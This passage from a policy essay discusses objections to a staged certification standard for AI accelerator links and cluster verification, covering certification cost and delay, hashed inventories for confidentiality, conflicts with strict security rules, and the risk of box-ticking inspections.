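Only an international agreement would probably require all of stage 4, because the outside checks are designed mainly for parties that don't trust each other. Baker and colleagues propose six separate ways to check such an agreement: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start sooner and might reveal a hidden data centre, which no test of a declared link can do. Baker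 and colleagues expect that the technical methods could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

### Objections to a staged standard

Cost is a reasonable concern, but certification costs little compared with a cluster. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification can easily cost more than $200,000. A single unit of 256 H100s costs about $12 million, and one certificate can cover every copy of a product. The delay is harder to accept, because ABI Research says certification takes 18 to 30 months, and a new generation of accelerators may be on sale by then.

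Manufacturers could shorten the wait by certifying a reusable encryption circuit instead of a whole accelerator. The November queue includes several such circuits for storage drives and phone chips. NIST is also working on automation, and atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* (2026) reports that a demonstration server has been running since 2025. Neither change would address the concern that encryption slows training, so regulators should see test results with encryption on and off before making stage 2 compulsory for large runs.

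The technology is changing quickly, as UALink's move to Ethernet shows, and formal standards age. FIPS 140-3 still relies on the 2012 edition of the international standard, although ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) has replaced it. Critics could therefore argue that it is too soon to set a standard, but chip designers need years of notice to add a signed counter or an encryption circuit. A staged standard could require the inventory immediately and publish the later stages as drafts, so that manufacturers can prepare for them without having to meet them yet.

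Large companies would probably find compliance easier because they have lawyers, security teams and direct contact with test laboratories. A rule based on one company's design could also exclude its competitors. Free test software and rules that describe behaviour rather than brands would help smaller manufacturers. The rule could also exempt operators of smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Incumbents would still have some advantage, since a new chip maker would have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of certification.

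The inventory is sensitive because it reveals the size and layout of a cluster, which would help competitors and saboteurs. The operator could keep the list on site and give the verifier a single hash computed from all of it. With a tree of hashes, the operator can later prove that one of 5,000 cable entries belongs to the original list by revealing that entry and about 13 hashes. Inspectors would still see the building, and the traffic counters could reveal when a company is training a model.

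Strict security can also conflict with outside checks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* forbids any connection between the protected network and external networks, so the operator couldn't send out the hourly hashes from stage 3 over an ordinary cable, and would have to carry them out on physical media or get an exception for a one-way device. Visitors also need a constant escort, which makes surprise inspections harder to arrange.

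Box-ticking may be the hardest problem to avoid. When the FIPS queue grew too long, the US programme issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* describes the result as "reduced assurance", and the certificates were valid for only two years. A new standard for accelerator links could face the same pressure if thousands of products needed approval at once.

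Planting faults would help, because it tests the inspectors as well as the equipment. If an independent team adds ten unlisted cables and the inspectors find six, the regulator learns that inspections can miss cables, which a completed checklist would not show. The team would have to change the faults each time, or operators and inspectors would learn to look only for the expected ones. Even a good result would apply only to the links. A thief might still be able to copy the model from an employee's computer, and RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.
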